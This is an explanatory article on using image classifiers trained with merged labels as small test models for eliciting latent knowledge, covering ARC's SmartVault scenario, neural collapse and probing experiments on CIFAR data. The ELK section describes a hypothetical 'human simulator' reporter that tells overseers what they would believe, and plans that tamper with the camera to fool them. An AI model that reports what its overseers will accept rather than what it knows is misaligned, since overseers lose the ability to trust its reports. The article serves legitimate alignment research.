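# Merged-label image classifiers as test models for eliciting latent knowledge

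## The problem of latent knowledge and the merged-label classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. Usually each kind of picture has its own label, but researchers can also train a classifier with a merged label, which covers two or more distinct kinds of image, called its subclasses. For example, every aeroplane and every dog in the training set might be labelled "class 1". The network then cannot output "aeroplane" rather than "dog". Its hidden layers may still process the two quite differently as they turn the pixels into an answer through a series of intermediate numbers called activations.

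People who work on the safety of advanced AI worry about a similar gap on a much larger scale. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out when its ordinary outputs do not show it. This is hard to study in large models because nobody has an answer key for what they have worked out. For a merged-label classifier, the experimenter can use the finer labels set aside before training as the answer key, which makes the classifier attractive as a small test model for ELK. How much researchers can learn from it depends on how closely it matches the original problem, which has more parts than the one-sentence definition suggests.

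### A camera, a diamond and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem through an imaginary security system in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the building's many sensors and actuators to keep thieves out. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to a human. Most of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person judges them by the video.

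Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor could hardly forecast such a video correctly without representing the tampering internally. For example, if a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and the screen later rips, a predictor that forecasts the rip must have represented the screen.

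The natural remedy is to ask the model what it knows. ARC's baseline proposal does this by adding a second output head to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. More generally, a reporter is any added component that answers questions from a model's internal state. Humans have to supply the answers used to train it, so the baseline uses scenarios they can judge with confidence, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The baseline then relies on the reporter still answering honestly in cases that humans can't judge confidently.

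Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the model represents as true. If the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that hold the diamond and converts them into an answer such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator ignores that record and works out what a human would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, including the human's mistakes. On the training scenarios the human is always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool a human viewer, which is when someone needs the answer. If the training data contain even a few human errors, the human simulator fits the data better.

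Better labels would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted human plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows about tricks that a viewer would miss. Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates a human who checks for every trick a human planner could have thought of. This reporter fits the planner's labels but still fails on an attack that exploits physics no human understands. They also consider penalising complicated reporters, since looking up a fact should be simpler than simulating a person. This fails when the predictor is large enough, because the translation from its internal terms into human ones can keep growing while the simulated human stays the same size. Throughout, they work in the worst case and reject a proposal once they find one plausible way it could fail.

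The contest that followed drew 197 proposals in January and February 2022, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, and most explored approaches that ARC had also considered. Researchers have since begun to study the problem experimentally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their hidden states can predict whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. It concludes that a model often has relevant knowledge before its outputs reliably express it.

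### Merge, train, freeze, read

The merged-label experiment starts from a data set that already has fine labels. The experimenter maps several of them onto one merged label, trains a network on the merged labels alone, and then freezes its weights. The experimenter then runs new images through the frozen network and records the activations at some layer. This is often the last-layer representation, the vector of activations from which the network computes its outputs by one final linear map. The task is to recover the subclasses from the recorded activations, and the experimenter scores the result against the fine labels withheld during training.

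One tool for the recovery is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to predict some property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it (with different letters) as softmax(Uh + c), where h is the vector of activations at one layer, U and c are a matrix and a vector learned in training, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They compare probes to thermometers because training a probe doesn't change the network. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. However, a probe with a great many inputs can memorize its training labels, so it should be judged by its accuracy on new images. Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the labels the network had learned, but they pointed out that a probe can use a different set, as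 a merged-label experiment does when it probes for subclasses.

Clustering, the other tool, groups activations by similarity without using any labels. The groups are unnamed, so someone still has to work out which one contains the dogs. Someone also usually has to specify the number of groups, which is a small amount of outside information. Clustering can work well. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) used five coarse labels to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The clusters were about as good as the original ten-class labels for training a probe.

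The observation behind the recipe predates ELK. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) presented a visual tool, *Blocks*, that takes all the images of one class, measures how strongly the network's responses to them correlate at a chosen layer, and sorts similar images next to each other. Its example of subclasses hidden in a single class is whole apples and cut apples, and different types of mushroom show up as separate blocks in the sorted chart. Such subclasses can activate different feature detectors inside the network and still activate the same output unit. *Class Introspection* (2021), which appeared five months before ARC's report, came closer to the language of ELK. It described a hypothetical classifier for apples and oranges that may know the difference between two colours of apple but label both "apple", because the training labels did not distinguish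 them. It proposed finding the hidden groups by applying explainability methods (techniques that trace which parts of an input drove a decision) to the existing classifier, rather than training a separate model to look for them. Its practical concern was that a classifier's overall verdict on a drug in a clinical trial might conceal a subgroup of patients.

There is no paper to credit with the comparison between merged-label classifiers and ELK, and it seems to have no clear originator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of forum posts on GreaterWrong, lists more than a hundred entries, the latest from April 2026, and none of their titles mentions an image classifier with merged labels. Titles are weak evidence, since the idea may well appear in a post or comment under another heading.

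### How a distinction can be present inside and absent from the outputs

A network with two output labels and a two-coordinate last-layer representation is enough to show the mechanism. The first label covers aeroplanes and dogs, and the second covers cars and cats. The hidden vector is (3, 1) for an aeroplane and (3, -1) for a dog. The final linear map uses only the first coordinate, a, and produces the scores, or logits, (a, -a).

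Both pictures then get logits (3, -3), which softmax turns into a probability of e^3 / (e^3 + e^-3), or about 0.9975, for the first label. Because the outputs are identical, they can't be used to tell the aeroplane from the dog, but the sign of the second coordinate of the hidden vector can. A linear probe can separate the two by putting its weight on that coordinate, and a clustering method that receives many such vectors, scattered a little around the two points, will find two clusters.

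The logits are z = Wh + b, where h is the hidden vector and W is the matrix of the final linear map. Moving h to h + tv, that is, by an amount t along a direction v, changes the logits by tWv. This leaves the probabilities unchanged exactly when every entry of Wv is the same number c, which may be zero. Each logit then rises by tc, and the common factor e^(tc) cancels when softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Any other Wv changes the probabilities, because two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant.

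The constant case is easy to overlook. If the final map in the example added twice the second coordinate to both logits, the aeroplane would get (5, -1) and the dog (1, -5). The gap between the logits would be 6 for each image, so the probabilities would still be identical, but a person who could read the raw logits would see the difference.

Networks of ordinary size have many invisible directions. With d coordinates in the last layer and K output labels, these directions form a space of at least d - K + 1 dimensions. A network with 512 coordinates in its last layer and five labels could therefore encode distinctions in at least 508 dimensions without affecting its output probabilities.

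The training loss does not directly determine whether the hidden layer keeps the aeroplane and the dog apart along an invisible direction v. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the hidden vector is Wᵀ(p - y), where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Its component along v is the dot product of Wv with p - y. This is zero whenever all entries of Wv are equal, because p and y both sum to one. The loss therefore does not push the two images apart or pull them together along v, but other parts of training may do either. The earlier layers share their weights across all images, so a change that helps with one picture moves others too, and W itself changes during training. Many training recipes also add a penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink whatever the task does not need. Late in training,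 last-layer representations with the same label tend to shrink towards one point, which is called neural collapse. Complete collapse would bring both vectors to (3, 0). The outputs would be exactly the same as before, but a probe could no longer tell the two images apart from that layer.

### Five questions for each case

An experiment can match the ELK problem closely in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask the same questions about each experiment.

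1. Does the network really represent the distinction? An accurate probe is not quite enough to settle this. The pixels already contain the difference between an aeroplane and a dog, and no later layer can add information that the picture lacked. What layers can do, as Alain and Bengio stress, is put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Some of that happens with no training at all. In their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, passing the images through randomly initialised layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A fair test therefore needs an untrained baseline, the accuracy of the same probe on a network with random weights. Christiano and colleagues offer a stricter guide, which they call informal and do not claim as a definition: some feature of the computation should track the fact robustly, and that tracking should be part of the reason why the model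 achieves a low loss. The second coordinate in the example fails this test, because the final map ignores it. Earlier layers may pass. Aeroplanes and dogs look so unlike each other that a network probably needs separate detectors to put both under one label, and those detectors do lower the loss. Where two subclasses look alike, the argument is much weaker. (Whether a network this small "knows" anything is itself in dispute.)

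2. Is the distinction absent from the outputs? The answer can change with the output in question. Suppose the final map gave the second coordinate a slight weight, so that the aeroplane got logits (3.1, -3.1) and the dog (2.9, -2.9). Both would still receive the merged label, with probabilities of about 0.998 and 0.997. The chosen label would hide the difference and the probabilities would leak it.

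3. Who supplies the probe's labels? If the experimenter trains the probe on correct subclass labels, the probe has a teacher who knows the answer. The operators of the SmartVault have no such teacher for the cases that matter. A probe trained on correct labels shows that the distinction is there to read. It leaves open how anyone would find it without those labels, and clustering is the more demanding test in this respect.

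4. Does anyone know the truth? An experimenter can withhold the correct labels from the probe and still use them for marking. This is the great convenience of the merged-label set-up. It has a cost, because people can tell an aeroplane from a dog at a glance. On such pictures a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers, and a perfect score cannot show which of the two the probe resembles. Separating them takes images on which the human labeller goes wrong.

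5. Does anything reward hiding? Adversarial pressure is any training signal or motive that rewards keeping a distinction from being read out of the activations. Ordinary merged-label training has none, as the gradient calculation shows. This counts against the analogy less than it may seem to. ARC's basic counterexample does not need a deceptive predictor either: the human simulator arises because human answers fit it as well as they fit the direct translator. Pressure enters at the next step. If the vault's search procedure relies on a human simulator, it will favour plans that fool people.

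Most of the image experiments that bear on these questions were designed to study neural collapse, how one network can learn from another's outputs, or which features make for good clusters, rather than to test ELK methods. The researchers chose their subclasses, layers and baselines for those purposes, so an experiment may answer the first question precisely but have no bearing on the fifth. They also had no reason to avoid correct labels when training a probe, because they weren't trying to find the distinction without them.

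## CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged in pairs

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), by Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu, contains a simple case of a merged-label network that keeps its subclasses apart. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu wanted to know whether the content of the images affects how a trained network arranges its last-layer representations, or whether the labels alone determine this, as the theory of neural collapse seemed to imply. To find out, they trained a network on labels that did not match the natural groups in the images.

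CIFAR-10's classes are numbered from 0 to 9. Yang and colleagues divided each number by 5 and used the remainder as the new label, so aeroplanes (0) share a label with dogs (5), cars (1) with frogs (6), birds (2) with horses (7), cats (3) with ships (8), and deer (4) with trucks (9). The numbering is unrelated to what the pictures show, so the pairs are close to random. The researchers saw the same pattern when they shuffled the class numbers and repeated the experiment.

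Their main network was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block. They trained it with every combination of three learning rates (the size of each training step) and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Six of the nine combinations ended with no errors on the training images, and two ended with errors on fewer than 0.5% of them. The ninth, with the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay, never reached a low training error. The main results use a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which the researchers describe as representative.

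### What neural collapse predicts

Papyan, Han and Donoho first described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network labels every training image correctly. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it by three properties, for data with the same number of images per label. First, the last-layer vector of every training image equals the mean vector for its label. Second, the label means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Third, the final map's weights for each label point in the same direction as that label's mean. A network in this state assigns each image the label whose mean is nearest to the image's last-layer vector.

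The first property would ruin a merged-label experiment, since the last layer would no longer separate aeroplanes from dogs. Real networks only approach this limit, so researchers track how close they are with a ratio called NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here C is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their own label's mean, and Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the label means around the overall mean. ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC1 therefore measures the scatter within labels relative to the scatter between them. Yang and colleagues calculated it for the five merged labels and found that it fell during training, as in earlier work on neural collapse, so their network had collapsed by the usual measure.

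However, a low NC1 doesn't rule out separate subclasses within a label, because the pseudo-inverse drops every direction in which the label means don't differ. In the two-coordinate network described earlier, aeroplanes sit at (3, 1) and dogs at (3, -1). If cars sit at (-3, 1) and cats at (-3, -1), the label means are (3, 0) and (-3, 0). All the scatter between labels is in the first coordinate and all the scatter within labels is in the second, so the product of the two matrices is zero, and NC1 is 0 even though aeroplanes and dogs are two units apart. If the final weights line up with the label means, as the third property requires, the directions that NC1 leaves out are the same ones that don't affect the outputs, so subclasses can stay apart in those directions without changing either.

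The belief that labels alone determine the representations came largely from theory. Many proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which ignores the images' content and lets training set each image's last-layer vector to any value. Such proofs give the same result whether a label covers only dogs or both dogs and aeroplanes, so they cannot show what happens to subclasses in a network that has to compute its vectors from pixels.

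### Distances between the original classes

To see what had happened to the ten original classes, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between them in the last layer. The distance D_ij is the average of ‖h - h′‖² over all pairs of last-layer vectors, with h from an image in class i and h′ from an image in class j. They drew the ten-by-ten table of distances as a heat map, with darker squares for shorter distances. Merged classes are numbered five apart, so complete collapse would produce three dark lines: the main diagonal, where each class is compared with itself, and a parallel line on either side, where it is compared with its partner. If the vectors reflected only the kind of object in the picture, the main diagonal would be the only dark line.

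The heat maps cover epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The main diagonal darkened before the two side lines, so the network grouped the images by kind before it drew together the kinds that shared a label. At the end of training the diagonal was still clearly darker than the side lines, although the network had long since stopped making errors on the training images. The subclasses remained distinguishable even in a network trained for 1,000 epochs.

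The diagonal is darker than the side lines because the aeroplane and dog vectors still had different means. To see this, let V_i be the average squared distance of class i's vectors from their mean μ_i. Then D_ii = 2V_i, while D_ij = V_i + V_j + ‖μ_i - μ_j‖². Subtracting the average of D_ii and D_jj from D_ij leaves the squared distance between the two class means. This distance doesn't measure how many individual aeroplanes had vectors among those of the dogs, since two classes can have different means and still overlap.

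Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each original class at random into two labels, so that the network had 20 labels for ten kinds of picture. Early in training the vectors formed ten groups rather than 20, and the ten-class pattern was still visible, though fainter, at the end. In both experiments the pictures shaped the representations before the labels did.

### Clustering, then a linear probe

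The Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test measures how much of the original ten-class information the last layer retains. The first stage uses t-SNE to reduce the last-layer vectors of the training images to two dimensions, one merged class at a time. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together and gives little weight to absolute distances, so a gap within a merged class can be obvious in the plot even if it is tiny compared with the distance between merged classes.

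Next, k-means divides the points in each drawing into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each of the five merged classes now has two clusters, so every training image has one of ten reconstructed labels, obtained without using the original ten.

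In the last stage, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the reconstructed labels from the full last-layer vectors. The probe is necessary because t-SNE has no rule for placing new points, whereas a trained probe can classify any image. They then ran the probe on the standard CIFAR-10 test images and compared its predictions with the original ten-class labels.

The clustering method's accuracy was over 93%. Knowing the merged label perfectly and guessing between its two subclasses would give about 50%. A probe trained on the true ten-class labels, using the same frozen network, had comparable accuracy, as did a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start with the same settings. Therefore, neither replacing the true labels with clusters nor withholding the ten labels while training the network reduced accuracy much.

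Yang and colleagues had already presented the 93% figure at the NeurIPS conference, in an abstract that did not yet mention a theorem. The full paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2023.

### What the test was told

The clustering used no subclass labels, but the test as a whole used some information about the subclasses. Most obviously, the researchers told k-means to look for two clusters in each merged class because they had put two classes there. Someone who did not know what a network had learned would have to guess this number. The photographs of dogs might also divide into close-ups and full bodies, and the aeroplanes into those on the ground and in the sky. A search for four clusters could return any of these divisions, and no one could tell from the activations alone which one the experimenter had in mind.

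The scoring also used the true labels. Clusters have no names, so the researchers tried every matching between clusters and original classes and reported the highest accuracy. Each cluster comes from a known merged class, so only two matchings are sensible within each pair, or 2⁵ = 32 in all, and choosing among them takes five yes-or-no answers.

Picking the better of the two matchings hardly inflates the 93%. Each merged class has 2,000 test images, so if the clusters were random halves, they would agree with the true division on 50% of the images, give or take about 1.1 percentage points. Picking the better matching would then raise the expected score only to roughly 51%.

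For ELK, though, those five answers are the important ones. A clustering method may split the security camera's videos into two groups without revealing which group contains the videos where the diamonds were stolen. A person can name the aeroplane and dog clusters by looking at one picture from each, but not when the two groups look the same. Methods that search language models for true statements without using labels have the same naming problem.

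The design of the data also helped. Clustering tends to find large divisions, and the largest division within each merged class is likely to be the one the experimenter wants, because the class contains two equally common and very different kinds of object. If tampering affected one video in a thousand, or changed the activations less than the time of day did, k-means with two clusters would probably separate day from night instead. The same paper's results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, already show weaker separation when the merged classes resemble each other.

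### Whether the five outputs would have been enough

Yang and colleagues clustered the last-layer representations but did not try the same procedure on the five output probabilities or the logits, so they did not test whether the subclasses can be recovered from the outputs alone. This control would have been easy to run, but it had no bearing on their question about neural collapse.

The chosen label is the same for a deer and a truck, but the small probabilities on the other four labels might distinguish them. A deer looks somewhat like a horse, so its remaining probability could go mostly to "bird or horse", while a truck's could go mostly to "car or frog". Even if the other four labels received only 0.2% in total, the logarithms of their probabilities would differ clearly between the two images, and a probe could use that difference. Other pairs may be harder to distinguish this way.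 Aeroplanes resemble birds and ships, while dogs resemble horses and cats. Since birds share a label with horses, and ships with cats, the remaining probability for an aeroplane and for a dog could go to the same two labels. These are guesses about which objects the network confuses, and its outputs after training would provide a quick check.

Complete neural collapse would eliminate the leak, but it clearly did not happen here. The question is how much of the remaining difference between the paired classes lies in directions that the final map ignores.

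Some evidence on this comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for useful structure in the last layers of teachers that had only a few labels. They often got better results when they first discarded every component of the teacher's activations that affected its outputs. In one test on CIFAR-10 with two merged labels, a student trained on the structure their method found reached 96.71% accuracy on those labels, against 95.75% for a student trained on the teacher's output probabilities. These results suggest that the components with no effect on the outputs contain something useful. The evidence is indirect because the experiments measure how well students learn, not whether the subclasses can be recovered from the outputs.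 Loo and colleagues also cite Yang's paper for the claim that last-layer representations contain information missing from the output probabilities. The claim is plausible, but Yang's experiments examine only the representations.

Evidence from larger models suggests caution. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether the logits of models that give text answers to questions about images carry information about the scene that the answer doesn't require. For one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe for detecting whether a category was present had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on the best hidden layer and 0.50, or chance, on the two largest logits. With a larger set of logits it reached 0.92. The amount of leakage evidently depends on how many output values the experimenter can see. Such models have a logit for every word fragment in their vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether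 a classifier's five outputs would leak as little as the two largest logits or as much as the larger set.

### A theorem about four clouds of points

Yang and colleagues also proved that a small network can separate subclasses that share a label. Their theorem concerns artificial data from four round Gaussian clouds of equal size. The clouds' centres are equally far from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. Two clouds have the label +1 and the other two have the label -1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the unweighted sum of its hidden neurons' activations. Training changes only the weights that lead into the hidden layer.

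Take two points, x₁ and x₂, from the first cloud and a third, x₃, from the second. All three have the label +1. The theorem states that after a certain number of training steps, with high probability,

‖h(x₁) - h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) - h(x₃)‖,

where h(x) is the vector of hidden activations for x and ≪ means "is much smaller than". Points from one cloud end up close together, and points from the other cloud with the same label end up much further away.

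In the proof, this comes from the random starting weights. Each neuron starts with a slight positive or negative response to the centre of each cloud. For the two clouds labelled +1, training amplifies a positive response and shrinks a negative one towards zero. Roughly a quarter of the neurons start positive for the first cloud and negative for the second, so they come to respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second. Another quarter do the opposite. The output adds up the responses of all the neurons, so the two clouds can produce similar totals while still activating different sets of neurons in the hidden layer.

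The theorem needs several conditions:

- The number of training points must be much smaller than the cube root of the number of input dimensions.
- The centres of the clouds must be far enough apart relative to the scatter around them, within a range that depends on the number of points and dimensions.
- The starting weights must be neither too small nor too large, the learning rate must be small, and training must stop at a set time.

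The CIFAR-10 experiment is far from meeting these conditions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, whose cube root is about 14.5. The first condition would allow far fewer than 15 training images, and the real network had 50,000. The stopping time matters even more for interpreting the result. In the proof, the neurons' responses stay small throughout, and the loss function approximates a standard loss only while the outputs are small. The theorem therefore describes an early stage of training. It helps explain why subclass structure appears, but it does not prove that the structure survives the long period in which training on the merged labels pulls the subclasses together.

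The researchers simulated a similar setting, with eight clouds of 500 points merged into four labels. They divided the average squared distance between subclasses with the same label by the average squared distance within a subclass, so that a value near 1 means no separation. The ratio grew with the number of input dimensions and the size of the hidden layer. Weight decay did not affect it, but in the image networks some combinations of learning rate and weight decay preserved the subclasses better than others.

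### The failure in VGG

The effect also depends on the type of network. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block, gave results consistent with ResNet's, but VGG, an older design that stacks its layers without shortcuts, did not. VGG's three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and were almost equally dark, so the subclasses showed no separation even early in training. Yang and colleagues call VGG a counterexample "to some extent" and don't identify the cause. The lack of shortcuts is an obvious possible cause, because shortcuts let later layers use earlier layers' outputs more directly, but the experiments don't isolate their effect.

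The published evidence is too limited to conclude that VGG loses the distinction, because it consists of distance tables, without a Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test or a probe trained on the true labels. Average distances can miss a small but reliable difference. Suppose the vectors of two subclasses each have a total variance of 1, and their means are 0.1 apart in a direction where the vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average squared distance is 2 within each subclass and 2.01 between them, so the squares in the heat map would look equally dark. But the means are ten standard deviations apart in that direction, so a linear probe would separate the subclasses almost perfectly.

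If VGG really does discard the distinction, the clusters in ResNet are not an automatic result of feeding different-looking pictures into a trained network. That would partly make up for the lack of a reported untrained baseline. Anyone using a merged-label classifier as a test model would also have to confirm that the subclasses are present in that particular network before blaming an elicitation method for failing to find them.

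### Confirmation and limits in later work

Loo and colleagues, including Wei Hu, who co-wrote the original paper, used the clustering step to train a student model. They merged the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into two labels, according to whether the class number was odd or even, and trained a teacher on those labels. They then clustered the teacher's last-layer representations with t-SNE and k-means and trained the student on the clusters. For comparison, they trained one student on the teacher's output probabilities and another on the true subclasses. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the two merged labels.

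| Data | Teacher and student | Output probabilities | t-SNE and k-means | True subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-92, ResNet-56 | 95.75 | 95.92 | 97.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-92, MobileNet | 92.91 | 92.97 | 93.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, MobileNet | 92.79 | 91.20 | 93.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-92, ResNet-56 | 72.87 | 77.39 | 86.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-92, MobileNet | 72.16 | 72.19 | 76.59 |
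| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, MobileNet | 71.45 | 68.15 | 77.03 |

Clusters improved the student's accuracy in four of the six cases, but only one gain was large. They lowered it in the two cases with a MobileNet teacher. The true subclasses gave higher accuracy than the clusters in all six cases, by more than nine percentage points in one. A student's accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the clusters were, since a student may fail to learn from good ones. Still, the results suggest that the near-perfect recovery of subclasses from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes doesn't extend easily to labels that cover five or fifty subclasses, or to other teachers.

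Recent theoretical work on collapse again takes the input data into account. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) gives conditions under which within-label scatter vanishes in such a model, and shows that training can achieve this for certain well-separated data. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) makes the claim in its title about the family of networks in which Yang and colleagues found surviving subclasses. This is compatible with their finding, because a global optimum is the state with the lowest possible loss, and a training run of 350 or even 1,000 epochs need not reach it. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice, but that supervised contrastive training can push a network towards it.

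Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to images with the same label and dissimilar vectors to images with different labels. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the 100 original classes merged into 20 labels. During training, they tested the network with a linear probe for the original classes, or subclasses. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% for some subclasses, then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the 20 merged labels did not drop. For a linear model, they proved that minimizing the loss doesn't by itself make subclasses indistinguishable in new images, but that the minimum-loss solution with the smallest weights does. They conjecture that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions gradually removes the subclass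 information.

This experiment differs from the CIFAR-10 one in its loss function, its data and its choice of merged labels, so it can't show which of these caused the subclasses to fade. It does give a practical reason to save copies of a merged-label network throughout training, because probing only the final version could miss a distinction that an earlier version represented well.

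## Two merged labels and ten output units: giving the network room to report

Yang and colleagues recovered ten subclasses from five merged labels by clustering a hidden layer. An experimenter can also give the network more outputs than labels, since the extra outputs may come to distinguish the subclasses. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) did this in *Subclass Distillation* to help student networks learn more from their teachers. A teacher with two labels gives its student little information, because its two probabilities sum to one and the second can be computed from the first. Müller and colleagues trained the teacher to divide each label into several subclasses, which the student could also imitate.

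To illustrate what a teacher's outputs leave out, they took a close-up of a horse's head and searched for the nearest images, using a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. By distance between logits, the nearest images were all horses, but the first similar close-up ranked only fifth. By distance between last-layer representations (which they call the penultimate layer), the nearest images were all similar close-ups. The label "horse" acts here like a merged label for heads and whole animals. However, this is one picture, and as with VGG's distance tables, the logits could contain a small but reliable difference that the distances don't show.

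### The summed loss

For the main experiment, Müller and colleagues merged aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer under one label, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks under the other. Their teacher was a 20-layer ResNet with ten output units, five for each label. One softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities, and the probabilities of each group of five are added up before the loss is computed:

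L = -(1/n) Σ_i log(Σ_{k∈G(i)} p_ik)

Here n is the number of images, p_ik is the probability of unit k for image i, and G(i) is the group of five units that belongs to the image's correct label. The loss depends only on the group's total probability. If an aeroplane's group has a total of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 whether one unit has all of it or each of the five has 0.198. Giving aeroplanes and cats different units therefore does not in itself lower the loss.

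The gradient can leave some units unused. Let S be the total probability of the correct group. For a unit in that group with probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is -p(1 - S)/S. Training therefore pushes hardest on the logit of the most probable unit, so one unit can end up with nearly all of the group's probability. The same rule can also divide the pictures between units by accident. If the random starting weights make one unit more probable for aeroplanes and another more probable for cats, training may widen both differences.

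### The auxiliary loss

To get the network to use all its units, Müller and colleagues added a second term, the auxiliary loss:

L_aux = -(1/n) Σ_i log[exp(v_i·v_i/T) / ((1/n) Σ_j exp(v_i·v_j/T))]

The vector v_i contains the ten logits for image i, shifted to a mean of zero and rescaled to a fixed variance. T is a temperature, set to 2 in this experiment, and n is now the number of images in one training batch. The rescaling makes v_i·v_i the same for every image, so the network can lower this loss only by making the logit vectors of different images less alike. Without the rescaling, it could lower the loss just by producing larger logits. In practice the network spreads the images over the units. The full training loss is L + βL_aux, where β sets the strength of the second term.

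The auxiliary loss uses no labels, and it pushes two cats apart just as it pushes a cat and a deer apart. If the units still end up matching kinds of animal, this is probably because a network tends to give similar outputs to similar pictures, which makes it easier to separate different kinds than to split up images of the same kind.

### How well the units matched the classes

Müller and colleagues scored the result by assigning each test image to the output unit it activated most, then choosing the one-to-one matching of units to classes that gave the highest accuracy. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

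| Labels in training | Output units | Auxiliary loss | Two-label accuracy | Ten-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10 | No | 95.6 | 93.5 |
| Two | 2 | No | 94.3 | – |
| Two | 10 | No | 94.2 | 39.3 |
| Two | 10 | Yes | 94.2 | 64.6 |

Someone who knows the correct group and guesses among its five classes will score 20% on average, which is the chance level. A network that uses only one output unit per group gets the same score, since that unit can match only one of the five classes.

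The 39.3% seems to come largely from idle units. Müller and colleagues measured how evenly the network used its units by the entropy of their use, which is 3.32 bits when all ten are used equally. Without the auxiliary loss, the entropy was 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally used units. A network that used exactly four units could not score above 40%, even if it sorted the pictures perfectly. With the auxiliary loss, the entropy rose to 3.19 bits, equivalent to about nine units.

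The best of the three runs with the auxiliary loss reached 70.2%, so it misplaced 29.8% of the test images. Most of its errors were confusions among cats, birds and deer, which make up 30% of the test images. The other units corresponded to original classes. If "most" means more than half, the network put about half or more of the cats, birds and deer in the wrong unit. The overall score therefore combines classes that the network separated well with classes that it separated badly.

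Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the units add to the two labels. A perfect division into five subclasses would add log₂5, or 2.32 bits per image. The best teacher assigned 73.0% of the training images to the correct subclass. They converted this to 0.94 bits by assuming that the errors are spread evenly over the other four subclasses. The estimate is conservative because errors concentrated in a few subclasses would leave less uncertainty.

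A student network could learn the division from the teacher's outputs alone. AlexNet, a small network, reached 68.3% on the ten classes and 91.4% on the two labels when trained to imitate the best teacher's ten units. It reached 90.1% on the two labels when trained to imitate either the teacher's two label probabilities alone or its whole last-layer representation. Müller and colleagues suggest that the representation includes directions irrelevant to the label, and that part of the student's training goes to copying them.

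### Faces, digits and advertisements

CIFAR-10 made the task easier because the number of units matched the number of classes. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, has no such match. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is blond. Müller and colleagues trained a network only to classify the faces as male or female, with ten units for each label, and it had an error rate of 1.51%. They then compared the units with attributes they had not used in training. They found a corresponding unit for some attributes, and published a chart of the share of blond people in each unit.

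This is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result. With 20 units and 39 other attributes there are 780 possible pairs, and any grouping of faces by appearance is likely to match at least one of the attributes. Müller and colleagues give no overall score for the match. Training a student network to match the units did help. Its error was 1.70%, compared with 1.83% when it was trained to match only the two label probabilities and 2.05% when it had no teacher.

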